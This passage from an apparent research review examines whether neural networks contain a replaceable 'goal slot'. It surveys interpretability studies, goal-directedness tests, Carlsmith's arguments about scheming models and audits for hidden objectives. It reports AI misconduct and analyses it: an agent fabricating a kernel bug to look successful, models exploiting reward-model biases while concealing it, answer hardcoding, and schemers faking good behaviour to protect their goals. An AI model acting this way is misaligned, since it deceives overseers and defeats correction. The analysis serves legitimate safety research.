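The network assigns negative numbers to the squares next to obstacles. The same weights that extend a route also spread these negative numbers back along it, erasing a route that leads nowhere and allowing another to form. If two good routes start from the same box, the direction with the higher number suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active at once.

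Their interventions confirm that the channels matter. Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Editing the movement channels changed the next action as intended in 88.1% of cases. After the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40×40 board despite training only on 10×10 boards, which would be strange if it were matching memorized positions.

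Taufeeque and his co-authors conclude that this network is a real example of what Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer. Their case is reasonable but depends on how search is defined. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined it as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this, since they could find no separate value for each plan. Their 2025 analysis did find competing routes and a way of choosing between them, but the choice depends largely on which route connects first. Short routes connect sooner, so the network favors them without representing their length. This preference results from the way the plan grows and is not stored as a separate value.

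Every level puts the boxes and targets in new places, so the network's machinery works for many different target squares. But the weights fix the rule that routes start and stop at boxes and targets. Someone who wanted the boxes lined up along a wall could perhaps mark those squares as targets. A goal such as pushing each box as few times as possible can't be set by marking squares, so the weights would probably have to change. The network has a slot for destinations, whereas Wentworth's hypothesis predicts a slot for many kinds of goals.

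### Moving the cheese in a maze

The best-known attempt to change a network's target came before most of this work. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so the network learned to head for that corner as well as for the cheese.

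About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese's position. When they wrote high activity into these channels at a square of their choice, the mouse often headed there instead of to the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they targeted every open square in 13×13 mazes and calculated the probability that the edited network would follow the path to it, adjusted to be comparable across mazes and squares. This probability averaged 0.647 when they edited a single channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11, so one channel had most of the effect. These figures are not the share of trips that ended at the chosen square.

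The edits had less effect than moving the real cheese to the same square. Without this comparison, a failed edit would be ambiguous, because the mouse might be unable to reach the chosen square or its target might not have changed. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the problem with a stone, which never moves and so behaves the same whether or not it "craves" cheese. Since the same network did better when the cheese itself moved, at least part of the shortfall came from the edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-tracking mechanisms outside the 11 channels.

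A small edit can move this network's target, and the network then pursues the new target fairly competently. This doesn't require search, because a goal-conditioned policy that had learned which way to turn for each marked square would respond to the edit in the same way. To show planning, researchers would have to find the route represented inside the network before the mouse walks it, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

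It is also unclear whether the edited channels represent a goal. They hold the position of the cheese, which is information about the maze. Editing the stored position may have the same effect as moving the cheese, giving the network new information without changing any goal it has, such as "reach the cheese" or "reach the top right corner". An edit that made the mouse avoid cheese, or look for some other object, would be better evidence of a goal slot.

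### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models are closer than game-playing networks to the general systems the hypothesis is about, but they are much harder to interpret. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They built an approximate copy of the model from features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognizable concept, and used this copy to trace how the model produces its outputs.

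In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, the first line of a rhyming couplet ends with "grab it", and the model writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A language model writes one piece of a word at a time, so it could have written most of the line before choosing a rhyme.

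When they then suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they also inserted the feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and changed the earlier words so that the ending made sense. The planned word was therefore a target that influenced the words leading up to it, and the model could work towards a different target without retraining.

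This is the clearest case of competent redirection in these studies, and it happened in a general-purpose system, but the edited target was only a subgoal. The model had chosen an ending in advance so that the line would rhyme, and "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit defeated that purpose. Whatever made the model look for a rhyme was somewhere else, just as a route-finder working on the stretch to Fresno keeps its final destination, Seattle, somewhere else. The example also shows two candidate words but not how the model compared them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* cautions that the explanations Lindsey and colleagues give are valid only for the prompt they studied, while an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

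Arghal and colleagues' 2026 study tested a language model on many grids, but it used probes only to read the goal's position from the model's activity, not to change it.

The overriding that Sandmann and colleagues found in chess may also occur in language models. Their paper cites studies in which the correct answer could be read from the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with one that agreed with false examples in the prompt or with the user. A language model could therefore plan towards one thing and output another.

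### When transformers fail to learn search

The successes so far come from networks found to look ahead. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, instead chose a task that requires search and tested whether training would produce it. They trained small transformers on graphs, which are sets of points with connections between them, to determine whether one point can be reached from another. They could generate as many examples as they liked, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

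With a suitable mix of training examples, the transformers learned to search within a fixed number of layers. The network stores, for every point at once, the set of points reachable from it, and each layer enlarges these sets by combining them. If one layer has stored everything within four steps of each point, the next can combine the sets for neighboring regions to cover everything within eight steps. At that rate, six layers are enough to cover paths of 64 steps.

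This partly answers Vendrov's objection that efficient search needs more sequential steps than a forward pass provides. Searching from every point in parallel takes a lot of computation but very few sequential steps. The method also suits changes of target, since the sets are the same whichever point the question is about.

But the transformers had increasing difficulty as the graphs grew, and neither adding parameters nor letting them write out the search one step at a time helped. Saparov and colleagues infer that increasing model size alone won't produce robust search. That is a bold conclusion to draw from small networks trained on a single task, since large language models have far more varied training. The results more securely show that a network can fail to learn a search process even when it has the capacity for one and its task rewards it. Proponents of the compactness argument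 would need to explain why training fails in such cases.

### Comparing the studies

Most of these networks learned one game or one task. Wentworth expects retargetable search where training is varied, so a specialized chess network with no changeable goal is only weak evidence against his view. A Sokoban network that can plan a route to any square is likewise only weak evidence for a process that can take on any goal. A stronger test would use a system trained on many kinds of goals, replace its target with one of a kind it had never pursued, and compare the result with a system trained for that goal from the start.

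| Study | Represents future steps and uses them | Same machinery for different targets | Editing the target redirects behavior competently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Yes, in hard puzzles | Not tested: always plays to win | Not tested |
| Cruz, chess | Yes, weakly by the seventh move | Some reuse at different depths, always to win | Not tested |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Yes, but later layers can override them | Not tested: always plays to win | Not tested: the edit changed the weight on safety |
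| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes, up to about 50 steps ahead | Yes, for target squares | Rarely: 4.6% for the next target |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | Yes | Yes, for target squares | Edited routes only: 56–99% |
| *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Sokoban | Yes, with a mechanism | Yes, for target squares | Edited movements only: 88% |
| Mini and colleagues, maze | Not shown | Yes, for squares in the maze | Partly: less well than moving the cheese |
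| Lindsey and colleagues, rhymes | Yes, for the last word of a line | Yes, for different words | Yes, for a subgoal |
| Arghal and colleagues, grid | Readable, but use not shown | Yes, for goal squares | Not tested |
| Saparov and colleagues, graphs | Yes, but only on smaller graphs | Yes, for points in the graph | Not tested |

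## Language models that are given goals in text

A user can change what a language model works towards by typing a different instruction. The same model will plan a wedding or look for a bug in a program, with no change to its weights. Researchers had to examine the internal activity of chess and Sokoban networks to find search and its target, but when a language model reasons in writing, much of the search and its target are in the text.

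### Search written out as text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass, and the next pass reads the text with that token added. This loop allows a kind of search that a single pass could not perform. Suppose a prompt asks for 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each number once. The written reasoning might go like this, with labels added on the left:

```
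try         8 × 4 = 32, and 32 − 8 = 24
check       the 7 is unused, so this fails
backtrack   start again with 4, 7, 8, 8
subgoal     4 × 6 = 24, so make 6 from 7, 8, 8
try         8 / 8 = 1, and 7 − 1 = 6
check       4 × (7 − 8 / 8) = 24, with all four used
```

Making 6 is a subproblem with its own target. While the model works on it, the outer target, 24, stays in the text, much as an ordinary program would keep it on the stack. Changing 24 to 28 in the prompt retargets the search, and similar steps can then reach 28 as 7 × 4 × 8 / 8.

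The loop removes several limits of a single pass. Vendrov's hypothetical network can run only 50 serial steps in one pass, but it could run up to 50,000 if it wrote 1,000 tokens. The text also preserves intermediate results, and the model's next attempt can depend on whether its last one worked. Millidge doubted that a powerful direct optimizer would fit into one forward pass, but he conceded in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that one could form across linked passes. He regards step-by-step written reasoning as a very basic kind of planning.

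Even when a model writes out its steps, it still has to make each decision about what to write in one pass, including the judgment that an attempt has failed. Later passes can reuse some of the internal activity from earlier ones, but only the written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most about 17 bits per pass. Writing out the steps also doesn't guarantee good search, since it didn't overcome the difficulty that small transformers trained by Saparov and colleagues had with large graphs.

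Experimental evidence suggests that language models can use text in place of internal memory. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suppressed a part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity that seems to hold intermediate results. The model then did much worse on school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly, but its performance fell far less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them all internally.

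### The prompt as a goal slot

The prompt is an excellent goal slot by the intervention test. It is small, often a single sentence, and can hold any goal that someone can put into words. Some systems make many attempts and keep the one that an evaluator, such as a reward model or a proof checker, selects as best. In those systems, changing the evaluator also changes the target.

Thane Ruthenis drew attention to this in an online discussion of OpenAI's o-series, models trained to reason at length before they answer. Critics of the hypothesis had argued that search takes too much computation for training to favor it. Ruthenis found it ironic that machine-learning researchers were now excited about using huge amounts of computation for what looked to him like generating attempts and discarding the bad ones. If that approach worked, he argued, much of what AI systems could do would depend on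 a search that anyone could redirect by changing one compact part, the prompt or the evaluator.

Rohin Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to retarget in this way, and pointed out that any chatbot already was. But he thought this had little to do with his disagreement with Wentworth. He still seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform the world would contain an explicitly represented goal that someone could find and replace. If changing the prompt kept working all the way to superintelligence, he would say "it turns out alignment wasn't a problem". In that case, models would never have started scheming or learned to exploit systematic mistakes in human supervision. Shah found this plausible, but when he assessed plans to retarget an internal search, he assumed that prompting alone had not solved the problem.

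In 2024, Wentworth compared the search he saw in written reasoning to AgentGPT, a program that had a language model break a user's goal into tasks and work through them in a loop. He added that this had not worked very well so far.

That verdict is out of date, because by 2026 developers were training models on long tasks in which they edit code and call tools over many turns. Gurnee and colleagues used ten thousand prompts from such training environments in one of their experiments. These agents can also fail in more elaborate ways. In one coding session described in the study, a model searched a codebase for a bug in the kernel, the core of an operating system. When it found none, it inserted one and decided to present it as a discovery. It had kept track of its assignment over a long session, but it ended up trying to look successful rather than to find a real bug.

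### How well models pursue the goals they are given

A goal slot is of little use if the system pursues new goals badly, but poor results can come from a lack of ability as well as from a failure to apply it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

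GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly.

The tests use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. In one test, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but its measurements are noisy. A single reading of an 8-centimeter block is typically off by about 0.8 centimeters, while the average of 16 readings is off by about 0.2. To find out what a model is capable of, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated thousands of towers that it would build if it estimated heights equally well while building.

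Suppose there are five blocks, and a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 centimeters. A model could reach 17.3 centimeters by measuring as well as it can, but it only reaches 16.7. It has gained 1.7 centimeters over the random average out of a possible 2.3, so its score is 1.7 / 2.3, or about 0.74.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Even the best two models seemed to fall somewhat short of 1 |
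| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models reached 1 |
| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The best two models scored very high |
| Combined | Measure, plan and build | The best two models again seemed to fall somewhat short |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The ranking of the eight models stayed roughly the same across tasks, so the score seems to measure a fairly stable property. The score also differed from raw ability. For example, two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building towers as instructed, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan them.

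Most of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when measuring a block's height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 centimeters, which is taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

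This matters for the argument from subproblems. If one search process handles both goals and subgoals, we would expect a model to estimate a height equally well whether that is its goal or a subgoal, but these models did not. They may have failed to apply the same process to the subgoal, or other pressures may have interfered with it. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring.

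The models tested are also old now. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out models trained to reason at length, because those models often invented the environment's replies.

In a 2026 successor study, Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI that does reason before acting, on text versions of grid mazes. When it had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in every run, so it can handle at least a simple subgoal. In the main tests, 97% of its moves were optimal on 7×7 grids, compared with 79% on 15×15 grids.

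In one comparison, which is close to a direct test of retargeting, they swapped the start and the goal. This changes the target but not the length of the best route, and none of their measures changed significantly. They also checked the model's wrong moves against the rough map of the maze that their probes had read from its activity. On average, 58% of those moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate map, with its goal intact.

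An agent can also pursue an assigned goal too readily. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-use agents on tasks where pressing on would be unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the agents showed an intention to press on in 80.8% of cases. GPT-4.1 did so in 84.4% and carried out the undesirable action in 54.1%. Models trained specifically to use computers did this less often than general-purpose models. So text can set the goal, but training still affects how much else the model considers.

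### Where the current task is inside the model

If a model follows a written goal, its internal activity must encode that goal. In 2023, Roee Hendel and colleagues found compact internal states that do this for simple tasks. They gave language models a few examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals. They then took the activity in a middle layer, at the point where the model was about to answer, and copied it into a run with a new country and no examples. The model usually still gave the capital. Even when the new prompt contained examples of a different task, the model usually did the original one.

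Hendel and colleagues called these states "task vectors". Eric Todd and colleagues independently built similar "function vectors" from the outputs of a few attention heads. Adding the vector for antonyms, for instance, could make a model produce an antonym in text that contained no examples of the task.

Like a goal slot, a task vector is a small, replaceable part that redirects the rest of the model. But naming a country's capital takes only one step of recall. The experiments show that a model can switch between learned functions, as a goal-conditioned policy does, but not whether a similar state could direct a long search.

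The 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues examined a wider range of contents. Its main idea comes from a theory that information in the brain becomes available for reasoning and speech when it enters a shared "global workspace" that many processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts deliberately planning a shopping trip with unconsciously adjusting one's posture. To look for something similar in language models, the researchers found, for each token, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write that token now or later, averaged over many contexts. Typically only about 25 of these patterns are clearly active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

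Many different computations use these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model answered questions about France's capital, language and continent as if each were about China. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

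The workspace can also hold something like a current aim. In one test, researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, and had it either repeat its last choice or switch. Patterns for words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared before it answered. Swapping one pattern for the other reversed the choice in both directions.

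This is evidence of a shared workspace that current goals pass through, but the workspace also holds facts, intermediate results and words the model plans to write. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which concepts are active but not how they relate to each other. If "key" and "door" are both active, an investigator can't tell from this whether the model is looking for the key or the door. To work as a goal slot, the workspace would have to mark one of its contents as the target, and nobody has found such a mark.

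The model also bypasses the workspace for routine work. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named a French author. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. A habit that is automatic enough could probably survive a change to the workspace in the same way.

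In a preliminary experiment, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the goal's position inside GPT-OSS-20B by patching in activity from a run where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. This changed the model's choice of moves only when they patched every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it writes its move. Patching single layers at the markers around the model's turn had no effect, probably because the rest of the model could still get the original position from the text. The goal is therefore easy to change in the prompt, but it is spread out inside the model once the model has read it.

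### Assigned targets and lasting dispositions

The ability to change a language model's goal by changing its prompt supports the hypothesis's first three claims, at least for the model together with the text it writes. Such a system can plan for a particular problem, use the same process on very different problems, and take its target from an identifiable place. This is weaker evidence about whether training would produce this arrangement on its own, because developers supplied the prompt and trained the models to follow instructions.

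The fourth claim, about a lasting final goal, remains open. A prompt applies to one conversation, but the weights persist across conversations and determine whether the model adopts the target in the prompt and how it pursues that target.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how much a model's weights can affect whether it pursues a goal given in text. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a hundred professional roles with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to bring in higher fees. They scored its behavior from 0 (it refused and told the user) to 1 (it promoted the hidden agenda), and the original model averaged 0.38. They then trained it to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. In the same scenarios, with the same instructions and no interruption, its average fell to 0.05.

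Models can also go along with a target that conflicts with their own preferences. In another test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to favor animal welfare or cheap food, and began its answer for it by choosing the option it had previously rejected. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for that option, although the word "BUT" was strongly active in its workspace. When they began its answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong account of someone else's preference, it argued for the error in only 3% of cases.

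A trained-in aim can be active even when the prompt is unrelated to it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its workspace at the start of answers to ordinary questions such as 17 times 23, but never in a comparison model without that training. The workspace starts afresh with each conversation, so the aim must be stored in the weights, and erasing the words from the workspace in one conversation would not remove it.

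Suppose three models are asked to plan a wedding. The first has a lasting goal of doing what its prompt says. The second has a different goal and follows prompts because doing so keeps it in use. The third has no single goal, only a collection of trained habits that includes following instructions. All three might plan the wedding equally well, and might switch to planning a funeral if the prompt changed. To tell them apart, an investigator would need situations in which following the prompt conflicts with other goals the model might have, or a way to identify its goals from its internal workings.

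## What a separable goal would mean for hidden goals

Carlsmith uses the word "schemer" for a model that behaves well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. A model that plans weddings only because following prompts keeps it in use is close to this. A schemer must know that it is in training and roughly how training works, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. It must also care about something beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity scored in training, and conclude that scoring well now is the best way to get what it wants later.

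A model could do all of this without a goal slot, but several arguments for expecting schemers are much stronger if the slot exists. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% in *New report*, the post announcing *Scheming AIs*, assuming that developers use baseline machine-learning methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their estimate is lower partly because they reject goal slots.

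### Reaching a scheming goal by a small change

Suppose engineers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and it learns to want round gold objects. It gets less reward than it could because it sometimes wastes time on gold buttons. Gradient descent could fix this by narrowing the goal to coins. It could also leave the model wanting round gold objects, but make it want as many as possible over all time instead of over a limited period. If the model understands its training, it can then see that it could collect far more after training, provided that training doesn't change its goal first. It will therefore ignore the buttons and collect coins for as long as training lasts, as the engineers intended.

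Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* examines the argument that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would tend to create schemers. By the time a model understands its training, its world model already contains the knowledge needed to work out how to score well. The model lacks only a reason to use this knowledge, and a great many long-term goals would provide one. If the goal sits in a slot, giving the model such a goal takes only a tiny change, because the planner and the world model can stay as they are.

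Carlsmith is concerned mainly because so many different goals could lead a model to scheme. If far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behavior, the high-scoring goal nearest to the model's present one may well be a scheming goal. He compares this to living in an area with a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones, where the closest restaurant will probably be Chinese.

If restaurants were scattered at random, the nearest would be Chinese ten times in eleven. But Carlsmith notes that the comparison works less well if the Chinese restaurants are all in one neighborhood. If they all shared one address, the nearest would be Chinese only once in eleven. Scheming goals may cluster like this, because a model that cares only about the current episode needs a longer time horizon before it can have any of them. Training also steers the model towards coins from the start, so the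 intended goal should be nearby too.

A more serious difficulty is that gradient descent can't jump to even a nearby goal. It has to get there through tiny changes that each increase the reward. If an episode lasts an hour, a model that cares about one second beyond it still has no reason to scheme, so caring about that extra second may not increase the reward. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection, but he doesn't think we can rely on it, because a network with so many parameters might contain a smooth path that nobody has thought of.

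The argument is much weaker if the model's goals are messy. Gradient descent would then have to redirect many habits and patterns of attention that all developed around events within an episode. It might also have to build the reasoning that connects a distant goal to good behavior now. Carlsmith thinks it would be easier to redirect such a model from pursuing round gold objects to pursuing coins than to redirect it to pursuing long-term power.

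Scheming could also arise without a small change of target. A model might pick up an ambitious long-term goal as a side effect of training, perhaps because its developers were trying to give it long-term projects, and only later realize that good behavior would protect that goal. Carlsmith takes this possibility fairly seriously, though he thinks it is unclear why training would produce such a goal. Before a model understands its situation, developers could penalize it for seeking power. But they might not have long to do this, because a model that has learned from huge amounts of text may already be close to that understanding.

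The counting argument for scheming is also easier to state if a system keeps its goal in a separate slot. A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* imagined a program that contains the words "The goal is" and then reads the random bits that come next in memory. This program is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness". If helpfulness takes 20 bits to specify, random bits would produce it about once in a million times. A messy system has no separate slot for random bits to fill, since the parameters that determine its goal also determine its behavior, and training adjusts them constantly.

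Another commenter doubted that training leaves a model's goals so undetermined. An agent trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right edge learned to go right, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make it go for the coin. The first commenter answered that such an agent can't scheme. A model that can scheme would go for the coin in every training episode whatever its goal, so moving the coin wouldn't correct its goal. That reply is fair but applies only to a model that can already scheme well.

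### Whether a scheming goal would stay the same

A schemer behaves well partly to protect its goal, so its strategy makes sense only if the goal survives training. Carlsmith, in *Aiming at reward-on-the-episode as part of a power-motivated instrumental strategy*, calls the strongest version of the claim that the goal survives the crystallization hypothesis. It holds that once a model starts to pursue reward for strategic reasons, its goals basically stop changing.

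The reasoning is easiest to follow with a clean slot. Suppose the reward R depends on the goal g in the slot and on the engine e that pursues it. Once g leads the model to aim for the highest possible reward, a slightly different g can't make it aim any better, so

∂R/∂g = 0

and gradient descent adjusts only e. The model becomes more capable and its goal stays as it was.

However, nothing in this equation keeps the goal fixed. Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that a model that behaves well so it can escape and make paperclips would behave just as well if it wanted to make staples instead. Since the content of the goal no longer affects the reward, any other influence on the parameters, such as a penalty on large ones, could change the goal from paperclips to staples.

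A paperclip maximizer that foresaw this drift would have less reason to play along with training, because doing so would help a future staple maximizer. The same would be true of the staple maximizer and nearly every other potential schemer. Carlsmith guesses that a model that expected its goal to drift like this wouldn't try to game its training at all. A clean slot is therefore not enough for crystallization, even though the hypothesis is most plausible with one.

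Messy goals would change for a different reason. Carlsmith imagines a trillionaire offering an altruist billions of dollars to spend on good causes if he stacks bricks in the desert for a million years. While he works, a machine will adjust every neuron in his brain to reinforce whatever he did when the stacking went well. If the crystallization hypothesis applied to him, he could protect his altruism just by stacking as well as possible. Carlsmith thinks he would more likely come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at a misplaced brick, because his abilities and values depend on some of the same habits and feelings.

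A looser version of the hypothesis may still hold. Training might turn a paperclip maximizer into a model that wants only blue paperclips. If blue paint took a tenth of the new model's budget, it would still make 90% as many paperclips, so the original model would have good reason to help it gain power. But the brick stacker's plan fails completely if he leaves the desert caring only about bricks. Carlsmith suspects that when training leaves little room for inefficiency, goals that keep changing will probably change a lot. A model whose goals have changed that much by the end of training is no longer a schemer, even if it was scheming at the start.

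Carlsmith also considers a more direct way for a model to protect its goal. The model could check whether it still wants paperclips and perform badly if it doesn't, so that any change to the goal would lower its reward. A goal stored in one place would give the model something definite to check. But gradient descent might remove this policy, and the check would probably have to detect even tiny changes. He thinks this would be very hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman.

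### Whether a messy agent could scheme

Messiness doesn't rule out power-seeking, since people are messy and still seek power. But Carlsmith sees some reason to think that scheming requires cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary good behavior does. An assistant that answers short requests can earn much of its reward through learned habits and tastes, like a bond trader who follows good rules of thumb without thinking each trade through. In a schemer, strategic reasoning has to control those habits, because the model must be ready to drop them when it gets a chance to take power. Otherwise its helpful habits could get in its way, just as the trader's rules would fail in another market.

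A messy schemer might also do worse in training than a model that likes its work, as Bob would on the factory farm. A schemer with strong habits from training could even stay helpful for a while after taking power. Carlsmith presents the higher standard for schemers as an intuition and doesn't insist on it.

Human goals are messy, yet some spies deceive their employers for years, so an AI system with messy goals could presumably do the same. But most people are not spies, and becoming one takes unusual planning and self-control. Messy goals therefore weaken the argument that training would produce schemers by default more than they limit the harm a schemer could do.

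### An objective that the system does not pursue

A system's explicit objective can be a poor predictor of its behavior. Belrose and Pope's hospital planner has the explicit objective of avoiding lawsuits, but its behavior depends on N, the number of operation plans it gets from a language model before a classifier picks the one that looks least risky.

With a small N, the planner mostly does what the language model would have done anyway, but a little more cautiously. Belrose and Pope compare the objective to evidence that shifts the language model's initial expectations about what a plan looks like. With a large N, the planner finds odd plans that the classifier scores highly, such as one where the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

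Suppose one in a thousand of the language model's plans is of this kind, and the classifier gives those plans the lowest scores. With 10 plans, the system has a 1% chance of picking one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. More search makes the planner useless, but it doesn't make the planner look for clever ways to prevent lawsuits. Belrose and Pope argue that it wouldn't blackmail the administrator into canceling all surgery, because the classifier learned what separates safe from risky plans in past records, and mentions of cleaning and checking would score better than mentions of blackmail.

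They accept that a real inner optimizer would be more sophisticated than this, but think it would still have to use scores from some internal classifier to select among its own computations, so the same problem would arise. But the example depends on a classifier that judges plans by their surface features. A planner that used a good world model to predict each plan's results, and counted the predicted lawsuits, might well score blackmail highly.

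Wentworth broadly accepted that an internal goal need not correspond neatly to anything in the world. But he expected training to push the goal towards a rough match with real structures, much as evolution and learning have done for people. Someone who read the hospital planner's objective would still learn very little about its behavior without also studying the language model that proposes the plans.

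In the same discussion, Belrose argued more generally that internal search is almost always harmless, and that "grabby consequentialism", the acquisitive kind of goal pursuit that people worry about, need not involve search. The route-planner and the Sokoban network are examples of harmless search. A hypothetical example of grabby consequentialism without search is a model that has learned from records of ruthless executives and takes every opportunity to acquire more money and influence, without working out a plan.

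Wentworth agreed that acquisitive behavior doesn't require search. He was more skeptical that general-purpose search is usually harmless, though he would accept that claim for weaker kinds of search. The examples of harmless search support his qualification. Route-planning software is safe largely because it can only consider roads, while a process that accepts almost any goal and draws on a model of the whole world has no such restriction. If Belrose is right that acquisitive behavior doesn't require search, as Wentworth thinks, inspectors could rule out internal search in a system that is still dangerous.

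### Reading a goal slot

If the goal sat in one slot, inspectors could read it there, but they would have to find the slot first. To locate the channels that track cheese, researchers can move the cheese and see what changes inside the network. They can't vary a model's own intentions so easily. A commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* thought this might make intentions especially hard to find, because researchers couldn't find them just by showing the system particular inputs and watching which parts respond.

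Inspectors would then have to decode what they found, since the goal would be expressed in the system's own concepts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to describe in words the internal activity of other models. The trained model outperformed the existing tools of its kind at revealing secrets that models had learned to keep. Such a description may still leave the role of the activity unclear. If the description mentions power, the model could be seeking power, avoiding it or answering a question about it.

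The hardest part may be telling a final goal from a subgoal. While a schemer is in training, the target of its planning is a high score, and a model that only wants high scores could have the same target. They differ in why they have it, but the schemer's final goal may have almost no effect on its moment-to-moment behavior. Inspectors could test for a subgoal by changing the circumstances so that the target stops being useful. For example, a model that wants its developers' trust only as a means to more freedom should lose interest in that trust once it is convinced that no more freedom will follow. But the model would have to believe the inspectors' scenario, and a schemer has reason to suspect a test.

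### What audits have found

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, March 2025) describes the best-known attempt to find a hidden goal in a language model. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 52 biases to uncover, and that not every team succeeded even after tens of hours of researchers' time.

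Teams had to identify the objective but didn't have to locate it in the network, and neither summary describes anyone finding a single place that held it. The game therefore shows that people can discover a concealed objective, but it isn't evidence for a goal slot. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to reading an aim from a model's internals when they found "reward" and "bias" active in a model with this kind of training, but they did not show that replacing those words would change its aim.

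Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and skepticism about AI regulation. For each behavior, they trained four versions of a language model, combining two ways to instill the behavior with two ways to stop the model from disclosing it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

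With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. It did best, at 58.0%, when another language model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining the network's internals helped less, and their usefulness depended heavily on how the target had learned its behavior. On models that had learned it from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

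The agent often failed even when a tool found a relevant internal feature. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers. When a tool found features in that model about the format of programming-contest problems, the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. With a tool meant to make models more honest, the agent succeeded 22.3% of the time, less often than with no tool, because the tool led models to admit to faults they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads.

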